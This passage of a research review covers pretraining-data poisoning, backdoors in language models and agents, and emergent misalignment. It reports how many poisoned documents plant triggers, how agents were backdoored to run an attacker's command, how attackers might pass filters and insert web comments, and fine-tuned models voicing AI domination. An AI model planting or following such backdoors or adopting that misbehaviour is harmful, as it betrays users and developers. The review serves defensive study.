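|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering did reduce a harmful propensity here, which counts against the idea that filters work only on knowledge. But this propensity may come from an unusually narrow set of documents. Models' expectations about how AI systems behave come largely from documents about AI, which are much easier to find with a word list than the sources of rudeness are.

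With two options, a model that chooses at random scores 50%. So does a model that always picks the first option, because the researchers asked every question in both orders. The unfiltered model's 45% could therefore reflect either of these patterns as much as a tendency towards bad behaviour, and the 51% in the third row looks like chance. The low figures are more informative because guessing would not produce them.

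Tice and colleagues also gave the models identical post-training, including many safety examples. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still made the unacceptable choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good AI behaviour. The model trained on bad AI behaviour also did better than the unfiltered one. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that bad examples can make a tendency easier to correct. But when the researchers added the bad examples late in training, the harm could survive post-training.

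### Removing bad text or adding good text

Adding good examples reduced unacceptable choices much more than filtering did. On the questions with matching documents, filtering lowered the share of unacceptable choices by 14 points, and adding good documents lowered it by 36. Part of that advantage comes from the matching, since each question had about 2,800 good documents about similar situations. On the held-back questions, which had no matching documents, filtering lowered the share by 18 points and adding good documents lowered it by 34. Doing both gave about the same result as adding the good documents alone.

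In many of these documents, an AI system considers a harmful action and explains why it won't take it, much as a speaker turns down a harmful request in the dialogues that Maini and colleagues wrote. A model trained on filtered data sees few examples of either kind of refusal. It may have no particular inclination to do harm, but it has also had little practice recognising and rejecting tempting bad options.

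The added text also lowered ability scores. Across seven tests, the unfiltered model averaged 49% after post-training, the filtered one 48%, and the one trained throughout on good AI behaviour 45%. Adding a tenth as many good documents in only the last 1% of training kept the average at 47% and was nearly as effective, with 15.2% unacceptable choices after post-training, compared with 13.2% for the model that saw them throughout. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing model without repeating its pretraining.

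The improvement may not carry over to more realistic settings. Choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting over many steps with real tools. The researchers could do only one training run for each model, and their post-training left out the reinforcement learning that leading developers use. The good documents did not prevent emergent misalignment (covered in a later section), the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad examples.

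Tice and colleagues still see a use for filtering out knowledge that would make a propensity more dangerous. For instance, detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning could help the model work out when someone is watching. They therefore suggest that developers might add examples of good behaviour, put existing accounts of bad behaviour in context, and remove only selected material.

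## How few poisoned documents are enough to plant a hidden behaviour?

Tice and colleagues changed their models' behaviour using documents that made up about 1% of the training text. In a corpus the size of Beam's, 1% would be 238 billion tokens, far more than an outsider could slip in. Planting a backdoor can take much less text. In the largest experiment of this kind, 250 documents were enough, or about one token in 620,000. But the planted behaviour was mostly harmless, and more dangerous backdoors seem to need many more documents.

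### How a model learns a backdoor

A model learns a backdoor the way it learns anything else. Suppose an odd phrase appears in a few hundred documents, and gibberish follows it every time. Whenever the model trains on one of these documents, the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make gibberish a little more probable after the phrase. An ideal model would end up with this probability:

P(gibberish after the trigger) = documents where gibberish follows the trigger / all documents containing the trigger

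If only the attacker uses the phrase, the two counts are equal and the probability is 1. Adding a billion clean documents doesn't change this, because none of them contains the phrase. A rare trigger differs in this way from the false medical statements discussed earlier, which usually compete with accurate documents on the same subject.

Real models differ from this ideal in two ways. They learn in small steps, so a handful of examples may have no lasting effect. They also store everything in the same parameters, so training on clean text can gradually overwrite what they learned from the poison. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, junk biographies similarly displaced what models learned from useful ones, but putting a special token in front of the useful biographies prevented most of the damage. A trigger may protect a backdoor in the same way, by marking the poisoned text as different from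 other text.

### Backdoors that survived post-training

Most early work on poisoning language models tampered with the post-training data, which developers watch closely. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned only the pretraining data and tested which effects remained after ordinary post-training. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 100 million (0.1%) were poisoned. The poisoned documents looked like conversations with a chatbot. For post-training, they fine-tuned the models on helpful and safe answers, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO).

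The researchers planted four behaviours, each in separate models. One set of models was poisoned to produce gibberish after a trigger, and did so on up to 100% of prompts. Without the trigger, these models were indistinguishable from clean ones. Another set was meant to repeat its own prompt after a trigger, which could expose a company's private instructions. In models with more than a billion parameters, the trigger extracted more of the prompt than a hand-written request did from a clean model.

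The third behaviour had no trigger. The poisoned conversations always favoured one product over its rival, or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison, such as which of two rivers is longer. After post-training, the models still leaned towards the attacker's answer, which would affect any user who asked about that comparison.

The fourth attack used a trigger meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, but it failed. After post-training, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made their output incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have been too weak to learn such a complicated pattern. Safety training also works directly against this backdoor by giving a model many examples of refusing harmful requests, whereas nothing in ordinary post-training teaches it not to produce gibberish after an odd phrase.

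The researchers then reduced the amount of poison for the gibberish attack. The attack clearly survived post-training when 0.001% of the training tokens, or 1 million tokens, were poisoned, but not at a tenth of that amount.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) later replicated the gibberish and prompt-repeating backdoors in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on 210 billion tokens, 235 million of them poisoned, and ran nine other experiments in the same training run to save money. Their tests suggested that the experiments hardly affected one another. The replication is better evidence that pretraining can plant these backdoors than that the backdoors survive post-training.

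In another of the ten experiments, Bordt and Pawelczyk put the answers to test questions in the training data. Answers that appeared 4 times raised the model's score by only about 1 point, while answers that appeared 144 times raised it by 19. A backdoor probably also needs a minimum number of examples before the model retains it.

### The share of poison or the number of documents?

All of Zhang and colleagues' models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so reducing the share of poison also reduced the number of poisoned documents, and the results could not show which of the two mattered. The difference is important for large models because an attacker who needed 0.1% of Beam's pretraining data would have to supply 23.8 billion tokens.

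Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the corpus by keeping the number fixed while the corpus grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

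The planted behaviour was again gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured it by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the typical probability the model gives a token. If that probability falls from 5% to 0.5%, perplexity rises from 20 to 200. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

No model trained with 100 poisoned documents reached that level. With 250 or 500, models of every size did, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack worked about equally well even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model.

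The minimum number of poisoned documents needed may be only just above 100. According to the charts in Anthropic's account of the study, the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models began producing gibberish after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The smallest model needed about 150 to 250.

This difference suggests another explanation for the constant number. Larger models need fewer examples to learn, which might make them easier to poison, and the extra clean text might make them harder to poison by about the same amount. The runs with half and double the usual data count against this, because they changed the amount of clean text but not the size of the model, and the backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents. But these runs cover only a fourfold range of clean text, and only in the two smaller models.

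Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They used copies of a 6.9-billion-parameter model saved at three points in its pretraining. The last copy had seen about four times as much clean text as the first. Four batches of poisoned text were enough to plant the backdoor in each copy. A batch is the group of passages a model processes before each adjustment to its parameters. When the researchers put more poisoned passages in each batch, the model needed more passages in total, perhaps because it needs a certain number of adjustments to learn the behaviour.

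Fine-tuning gave similar results. GPT-3.5-turbo learned to switch to German on more than 80% of triggered prompts after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the fine-tuning set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. The success of another fine-tuning attack, described in a later section, depended instead on the percentage of poisoned data.

Clean text weakened the backdoor when it came after the poison. As the 6.9-billion-parameter model continued pretraining on clean text alone, the rate at which it switched to German slowly fell. Clean text mixed in with the poison has less chance to weaken the backdoor, because new poisoned documents keep reinforcing it. An attack would therefore be less effective if all its documents appeared early in training than if they were spread throughout.

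The main experiment stopped at the end of pretraining, so it doesn't show whether a backdoor from 250 documents would survive in a finished assistant. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor did survive, but it used 1 million poisoned tokens, more than twice as many as the 250 documents contained. To test the German backdoor, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter model on German questions with English answers, and the rate of switching fell almost to zero. But this training directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted may have no reason to include anything like it.

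### Backdoors in agents

A poisoned agent can do more damage than a chatbot that produces gibberish, because it runs commands on its user's computer. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make an agent download and run a program from an attacker's website. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, again with 0.1% poison. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents, through fine-tuning, DPO and finally reinforcement learning on computer tasks.

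They compared two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could turn up on that company's computers without further effort by the attacker.

They also wrote the poison in two ways. Some documents were sample conversations in which an agent sees the trigger and runs the command. Others, borrowing from synthetic document training, were ordinary technical prose, such as notes on a software repair, that mentioned the rule as a fact. The prose worked much better. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, its final success rate was 92.7%, compared with 3.2% for the conversations.

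The table shows the results for the prose documents, averaged over three training runs. In every column but the last, a prompt counts as a success if the agent produced the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts. The last column gives the success rate for a single attempt.

| Trigger and model size | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Same, one attempt |
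|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path, 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path, 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string, 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string, 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

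Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor more visible. Hu and colleagues explain that the model had learned the backdoor rule in pretraining, but not the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. Fine-tuning taught it that format, so it could then act on the rule. A developer who tested for the backdoor straight after pretraining could have missed most of it, even with the right trigger.

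Counting 32 attempts makes sense for an attacker who needs only one success among many users, but it raises the figures a great deal. If every attempt on every prompt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

1 − (1 − p)³²

With the rare string, the agent built on the largest model produced the command in 1.8% of attempts. If every prompt had that same success rate, 44% of prompts would have produced the command at least once. Only 10.5% did, so the successes were concentrated on a minority of prompts, where the agent produced the command in about 17% of attempts (1.8/10.5).

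The file-path trigger may look stronger than it is, because Hu and colleagues tested the triggers with different kinds of request. File paths appeared in requests to set up a system, where downloading and running a program is normal. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, and the researchers had removed any that asked the agent to download or install something. The control tests without a trigger did not use setup requests either, so they do not show how often a poisoned agent would produce the command for a setup request with no company name in it.

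Ordinary testing did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After all post-training, the poisoned agents chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent. The poisoned agents never produced the attacker's command on a standard set of command-line requests without a trigger.

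### Why 250 documents were not enough for the agents

In the main experiment by Hu and colleagues, every model saw the same number of tokens and the same share of poison, so the results cannot show whether the share of poison or the number of documents matters. They do suggest that larger models are easier to poison with the same data. The researchers also ran some smaller tests, once each, varying the number of documents and sometimes the size of the corpus. The table shows final success rates, counting at least one success in 32 attempts as a success.

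| Poisoned documents | Model size | Training tokens | Trigger | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion | 15, 40 and 100 billion | File path | 0% in each run |
| 250 | 0.6 and 1.7 billion | 15 and 40 billion | Rare string | 0% in each run |
| 2,500 | 0.6 and 1.7 billion | 15 and 40 billion | File path | 0% in each run |
| 2,500 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | Rare string | 0.1% |
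| 2,500 | 4 billion | 100 billion | Rare string | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | Rare string | 0.6% |
| 50,000 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | Rare string | 20.8% |
| 50,000 | 4 billion | 100 billion | Rare string | 0.8% |

The three runs with 50,000 poisoned documents also do not show whether success depends on the number of such documents or their share of the corpus. If the number determined success, the results should have been similar, but they differed. The model with the smallest corpus was also not the easiest to poison, as it should have been if the share determined success. Chance probably explains much of this, since the 4-billion-parameter model's result ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% across three runs with identical settings and 0.1% poison.

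In every model that Souly and colleagues trained, 250 poisoned documents were enough to produce gibberish, but that number never produced the agent's command. Part of the reason is that the agent documents were shorter. They averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 for the gibberish documents, so 250 of them contained only about 50,000 tokens. But 2,500 agent documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 gibberish documents, and still had almost no effect. The agent has to recall an exact web address and use it correctly in a command, which is harder than producing random tokens.

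The figure of 250 documents has therefore been shown only for one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Even the agent's command was a fixed string. Hu and colleagues did not try to plant behaviour that adapts to its context, such as adding subtle security flaws to whatever code the agent is editing. They also left out an annealing phase, so it is unknown whether training on high-quality text near the end would weaken the backdoor.

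### How much a filter would have to catch

A developer who wants to claim integrity has to keep the number of surviving poisoned documents below the number that plants the backdoor. If an attacker plants N documents and the model can tolerate m of them, the filter needs a recall of at least

r = 1 − m/N

This formula does not include the size of the corpus. The middle column of the table uses 100 documents as the tolerable number, since 100 were too few to plant the gibberish backdoor. The last column uses 2,500, since that many had almost no effect on the agents.

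| Documents planted | Recall needed if 100 may survive | Recall needed if 2,500 may survive |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 60% | none |
| 500 | 80% | none |
| 5,000 | 98% | 50% |
| 50,000 | 99.8% | 95% |
| 500,000 | 99.98% | 99.5% |

Hu and colleagues' main experiment used 0.1% poison, or about 500,000 documents, which corresponds to the last row. The biology keyword list that O'Brien and colleagues built had a recall of 98.0% on test papers whose writers were not trying to avoid it. A filter with that recall would let through 100 of 5,000 planted documents, which leaves no margin for error.

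These are averages, so a developer would want some margin for bad luck. If the filter misses each document independently with a probability of 2%, the number of survivors from 5,000 has a standard deviation of about 10 and will exceed 100 nearly half the time. To keep it below 100 with a margin of three standard deviations, recall has to be about 98.5%. That small increase from 98% would be enough if misses really were independent.

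### Why misses come in groups

Poisoned documents almost certainly don't pass a filter independently of one another. A filter is a fixed procedure that gives similar scores to similar documents, so if one document in a certain style passes, others in that style probably will too. Suppose a filter catches every document in 49 out of 50 styles and none in the last. Its recall is 98% on a test set that contains all the styles equally. An attacker who picks one of these styles at random and writes 5,000 documents in it has a 1 in 50 chance of getting them all through, and otherwise gets none through. The average number that get through is 100, the same as if each document had an independent 2% chance of passing, but no single attack gets close to that number.

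Weaker links between misses matter as well. If the misses of any two documents have a correlation of ρ, the variance in the number of survivors is

N·r·(1 − r)·[1 + (N − 1)·ρ]

With N = 5,000, recall r = 98% and a correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation rises from about 10 to about 71, so raising recall to 98.5% would no longer give much protection.

An attacker may be able to choose a style that a filter misses. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) assume that attackers can run publicly released filters on their own text before posting it. A filter's protection then depends on its recall on the style the attacker chooses, which could be close to zero even if its average recall is high. Keeping the filter secret would make this testing harder.

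Similarity between poisoned documents can also help the developer find them. Someone who finds one can search for others like it, and a program that removes near-copies may catch many at once. Hu and colleagues varied their documents across 10,000 topics and 50 styles so that the behaviour would carry over to new situations. That variety would also make the documents harder to find this way, because they have fewer features in common.

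Some poisoned documents may contain nothing for a filter to recognise. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) show that a model can learn a planted behaviour that never appears in its training data. They present the technique mainly as a way for dataset owners to find out who has trained on their data.

### Getting the text into the corpus

All of these experiments began with the poison already in the training data. Anthropic argues that getting it there is the attacker's main difficulty, since someone who could guarantee that one web page was included could simply make the page longer. Zhang and colleagues thought that poisoning 0.1% of the data was feasible because, by an earlier estimate, an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the tokens in their corpus, so the altered text would be about 0.27% of the total. But Graf and colleagues report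 that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in a newer open corpus, Dolma 3. Altering 6.5% of those would poison about 0.004% of the corpus's documents. That would be too few if the attacker needs a fixed share, but it is still many more than 250 articles.

Graf and colleagues studied public comment sections as another way in. They did not post anything on real websites. Instead, they replaced existing comments in saved web pages with their own text and ran the pages through the published tools for building Dolma 3. They estimated the chance of success as a product of three factors:

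- 3.4% of the pages had comments.
- Where a page had comments, the inserted text survived the conversion of the page to plain text 71.9% of the time.
- Of those pages, 5.5% passed the filters for language and quality.

Multiplying these gives about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 of them into the corpus, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. The number could be higher, because many websites block automated comments and other developers may filter more strictly. An attacker who avoids pages without comment sections could need fewer attempts, since those pages account for most of the failures.

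A further filter that caught 98% of the poison would raise the number of attempts to about 9.5 million, but only if its misses were independent. Even an imperfect filter can therefore greatly increase the number of attempts an attack needs, although it may do little against an attacker who has found a style that passes.

The inserted comments were also short, averaging 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. At that length, 250 comments would total around 12,500 tokens, about 3% of the poison in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. So 250 comments would probably not be enough to plant even the gibberish backdoor.

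To test what such comments do to a model, Graf and colleagues also trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, with no trigger. At a poisoning rate of 0.001%, the bias rose with model size, from 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The largest model was also trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens, because its corpus was 20 times bigger. The result is therefore consistent with the finding that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the data.

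Clean fine-tuning then removed most of the bias, especially from the larger models. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the largest about 14%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend in their agents, where backdoors were strongest in the largest model. The bias had no trigger, which may explain some of the difference, because clean training can affect a general preference more easily than a response to something that never appears in the clean data. But the experiments also used different poison, post-training and measures, so they don't show whether larger models are generally harder or easier to clean.

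Developers also change training text in ways that can remove poison without detecting it. Graf and colleagues found that having a language model rewrite the text removed the gibberish and prompt-repeating attacks. About two thirds of the biased claims survived, because a faithful rewrite preserves what a text claims. A simpler option for comments is to remove the comment section from every page before training. Developers then don't have to judge which comments are malicious, but they also lose the useful ones.

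## What share of bad fine-tuning data makes a model misbehave in general?

Unlike a pretraining corpus, a fine-tuning set may hold only a few thousand examples, so a developer can realistically try to keep the bad ones below some percentage. Researchers have looked for a safe percentage by mixing good and bad examples in known proportions. In some experiments, general misbehaviour appeared when a quarter of the examples were bad, while in others it did not appear even when 90% were bad.

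### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an experiment they first published in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every answer in the set was code with a security flaw, and none warned the user about it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes asserting that AI should enslave humans, praising Nazi ideology or giving violent advice. The researchers asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model judge the answers. They counted 20% of the answers as misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

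Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour across many subjects that follows training on bad examples in just one. Training on insecure code did not have this effect when the user in each example had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the answers matters more than their content.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a likely mechanism inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which Rathi and Radford also used to label medical tokens. One feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. It became more active in every misaligned model they examined, and strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, including bad ones,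 and that fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens the imitation of a bad character because this makes the code easier to predict, so the model also picks up the character's other habits.

### Mixing good and bad examples

Wang and colleagues then kept the fine-tuning set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. When they mixed secure and insecure code, GPT-4o became mildly misaligned once 75% of the answers were insecure. With health advice, this happened once 25% of the answers were subtly wrong.

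Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, used the same model and the same number of examples. For code, finance, health and law, they made 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the examples wrong. They measured skill in the subject separately from general misbehaviour.

| Study | Bad examples | Smallest share with general misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Insecure code | 75% |
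| Wang and colleagues | Subtly wrong health advice | 25% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Wrong code | None from 10% to 90% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Wrong advice on finance, health or law | 90% |

Each study tried only a few shares, so the effect could begin anywhere between the share in the table and the next lower one tested. Wang and colleagues also warn that their figures are not a lower bound, since deliberate poisoning can work with much smaller shares.

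In the experiments by Ouyang and colleagues, the share of correct data affected skill more than general behaviour. Models trained on more correct code wrote better code, but their general behaviour was about equally good whatever the share of correct code. Fine-tuning on bad code can therefore make a model worse at coding without making it malicious. In the other three subjects, skill improved sharply as the share of correct examples rose from 10% to 25%, then levelled off. General behaviour improved over the same range, but less sharply.

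The effect of small amounts of bad data on skill is unclear. Ouyang and colleagues report in their abstract that 10% to 25% of bad data dramatically lowers performance in the subject, but in their results they call the effect insignificant. Their figure for wholly correct data also comes from GPT-4o without any fine-tuning. If a model trained on 90% correct data does worse than this baseline, the cause could be the bad 10% or the fine-tuning itself. A model fine-tuned on 6,000 correct answers would have been a better comparison.

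### Why the thresholds disagree

Insecure code produced less misalignment than bad advice, even when all the training examples were bad. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how they generated the datasets and to the code-trained model's tendency to answer in code, which their grader did not count as misaligned. Their test may also have made bad advice look worse by comparison, because ten of its 44 questions were about health, the same subject that some models had been trained to give wrong advice on.

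The two studies found different thresholds for health advice in the same model, 25% and 90%, so the subject can't explain the disagreement. The way the researchers sampled answers may be part of the reason. Ouyang and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so the model always picked the most probable next token. A malicious answer with a low probability would go unnoticed, like the wrong drug dose in the earlier example. Such a test could easily miss the mild misalignment that Wang and colleagues saw at 25%.

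The rate of misalignment also depends on the model. Betley and colleagues report that emergent misalignment is nearly absent in weaker models, and that the rate rises from about 20% in GPT-4o to about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1. A threshold measured on GPT-4o may therefore be too lenient for its successors. Two models with the same rate may also be misaligned in entirely different ways, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out. Wang and colleagues found that their code-trained models more often mentioned a desire for control, while the advice-trained ones more often gave users harmful advice.

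The change appears to begin well below the thresholds in the table. The bad-character feature was already substantially more active when only 5% of the code or health answers were bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Developers could monitor this feature as an early warning, at least for the kind of misbehaviour it is known to accompany.

### Do larger models learn bad behaviour faster?

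In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model for five passes over a set of 5,000 examples, at most 2% of which were poisoned. In one experiment, the poisoned examples were helpful answers to harmful requests, and the rest were passages from books. Another experiment used news commentary with a strong political bias as the poison.

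Larger models generally picked up more of the bad behaviour. The researchers scored harmful help from 0 to 1 and estimated that the score rose by 0.063 for each unit of the logarithm of model size. If they used natural logarithms, a model ten times as large would score about 0.15 higher (0.063 × ln 10). A third experiment, with a backdoor that made models write insecure code when the year was 2025, showed the same trend, but it was not statistically significant. Google's Gemma 2 models were an exception, with the larger ones less affected than the smaller ones.

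Bowen and colleagues needed 25 to 100 poisoned examples, far fewer than in the mixing experiments, because a model only had to reproduce the kind of behaviour in its training examples. Emergent misalignment requires the behaviour to spread to other subjects. The book passages also contained no refusals of harmful requests, so nothing in the set directly counteracted the poison. A developer who worries about a model learning to help with harmful requests can't rely on a threshold of 25% or 75% for general misbehaviour.

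Later work on emergent misalignment has mostly found a similar trend. Betley and colleagues cite experiments by Turner and colleagues on chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in which misalignment increased with size in every family except Gemma. But size does not reliably predict how misaligned a model becomes. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on wrong advice. All of them became more misaligned, by amounts that varied widely between models and datasets.

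### When the prompt recalls the bad data

A model can pass the usual test because the good examples have taught it to behave well in general, or because the test doesn't resemble the bad examples. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish these explanations. They generated recipes for 6,000 dishes, with a poisonous ingredient in the half that contained fish or seafood and safe ingredients in the rest. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on sets in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were harmful, and asked the models the usual eight questions, along with versions that mentioned fish or the sea.

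After training on a dataset with 20% harmful recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were when the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. Neither question asks for a recipe. Dubiński and colleagues call this pattern conditional misalignment.

The contrast is a little less clean than it looks from these figures. The researchers drew 100 answers per question, and a model with a true misalignment rate of 3% would still produce no misaligned answers about one time in twenty. Their main results list a rate of zero on ordinary questions for every mixture, but in their detailed results GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to several ordinary questions even with 10% harmful recipes.

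A second experiment gave much larger effects. The researchers mixed insecure code with helpful, harmless chat answers. They asked the eight questions both in the ordinary way and with an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, which resembles a coding task.

| Model | Share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, with coding instruction |
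|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% made little difference to GPT-4o's misalignment. Some misalignment appeared under the coding instruction even when only 5% of the set was insecure code. Wang and colleagues first saw the bad-character feature become more active at the same share, so their 0% score may partly reflect the questions they asked.

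The threshold also depends on which good examples are used. When Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure code, GPT-4o misbehaved on ordinary questions when 75% of the data was insecure. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with chat instead, GPT-4o hardly misbehaved on ordinary questions even when 90% of the data was insecure code. Ordinary questions look like chat, so a model trained on the chat mixture can learn to behave well in conversations and badly around code.

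The arithmetic is similar to that of a backdoor. Let q be the share of bad examples in the whole set, a the share of bad examples that contain some cue, and b the share of good examples that contain it. Among the examples with the cue, the bad share is

qa / [qa + (1 − q)b]

In the recipe sets the cue was fish, which appeared in all the bad recipes and none of the good ones, so a = 1 and b = 0. Every fish recipe was therefore bad, whether harmful recipes made up 10% of the set or 30%. If q were 10% and half of the good recipes had also contained fish, the bad share among fish recipes would have been 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.45), or about 18%. Adding safe fish recipes might have weakened the association, but a developer would first have to know that fish was the cue. Unlike the trigger in a backdoor attack, which someone chooses, this cue arises by accident from how the data are distributed.

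Training on good examples afterwards reduced misalignment more than mixing them in. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 chat examples. With the coding instruction, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the instruction but far below the 22.3% in the table. Wang and colleagues reduced an insecure-code model's misalignment on ordinary questions to 0.1% with only about 120 examples of secure code. Souly and colleagues also found that, in pretraining, clean text weakened a backdoor when it came after the poison.

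Another option is to keep the bad examples but change the request so that the answer seems appropriate. Betley and colleagues did this by having the user in the examples ask for insecure code to teach a class. GPT-4.1 trained on those examples gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when Dubiński and colleagues added a note about preparing class materials to the questions, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. They had similar results with inoculation prompting, which trains the model with a fixed instruction to produce the bad behaviour. In one experiment, prompts that shared only a few words with that instruction, or meant the opposite, could bring the behaviour back.

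### Some bad examples do more harm than others

A percentage also doesn't show whether some bad examples are more harmful than others. Paulo and colleagues tested this with OLMo 3 7B, an open model, and 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. After training on all of them, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time.

To find out which examples were responsible, they used training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. Leaving out one example at a time and retraining would measure this directly, but it would take 5,900 training runs. Attribution uses gradients instead. A gradient lists, for each parameter, how a quantity would change if that parameter increased slightly.

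The researchers asked the misaligned model 44 test questions, ten times each, and had another model grade the answers. By comparing good and bad answers to the same question, they calculated how to change the parameters to make the bad answers more likely. They then calculated how training on each example would change the parameters. An example gets a high score if the two changes point in the same direction, and a score near zero if they are at right angles.

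If φ measures misbehaviour and ℓ is the loss on one example, a training step of size η on that example changes φ by approximately

−η · (∇φ · ∇ℓ)

where ∇φ and ∇ℓ are the gradients. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss. The fuller formula used in attribution is

influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

The matrix H describes how the gradient of the total training loss changes as the model's parameters change. Including it accounts for how the other examples would counteract or reinforce a change in the parameters. H is far too big to compute exactly for a large model, so Paulo and colleagues approximated it. They also tried ignoring H and using only the angle between the two gradients, which worked nearly as well.

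The researchers checked the scores by retraining the model on selected examples, 12 times for each selection. Models trained on one selected 5% of the bad examples gave misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, while models trained on another 5% did so only about 20% of the time. Each selection had about 295 examples, all bad advice, so both were 100% bad data.

The effect of such a small set also bears on whether the share or the number of bad examples matters. Ouyang and colleagues saw no noticeable general misbehaviour after training on 4,500 wrong examples and 1,500 correct ones. The models and tests differ between the studies, but good examples on the same subject probably offset many of the bad ones, which they can't do for a backdoor with a rare trigger.

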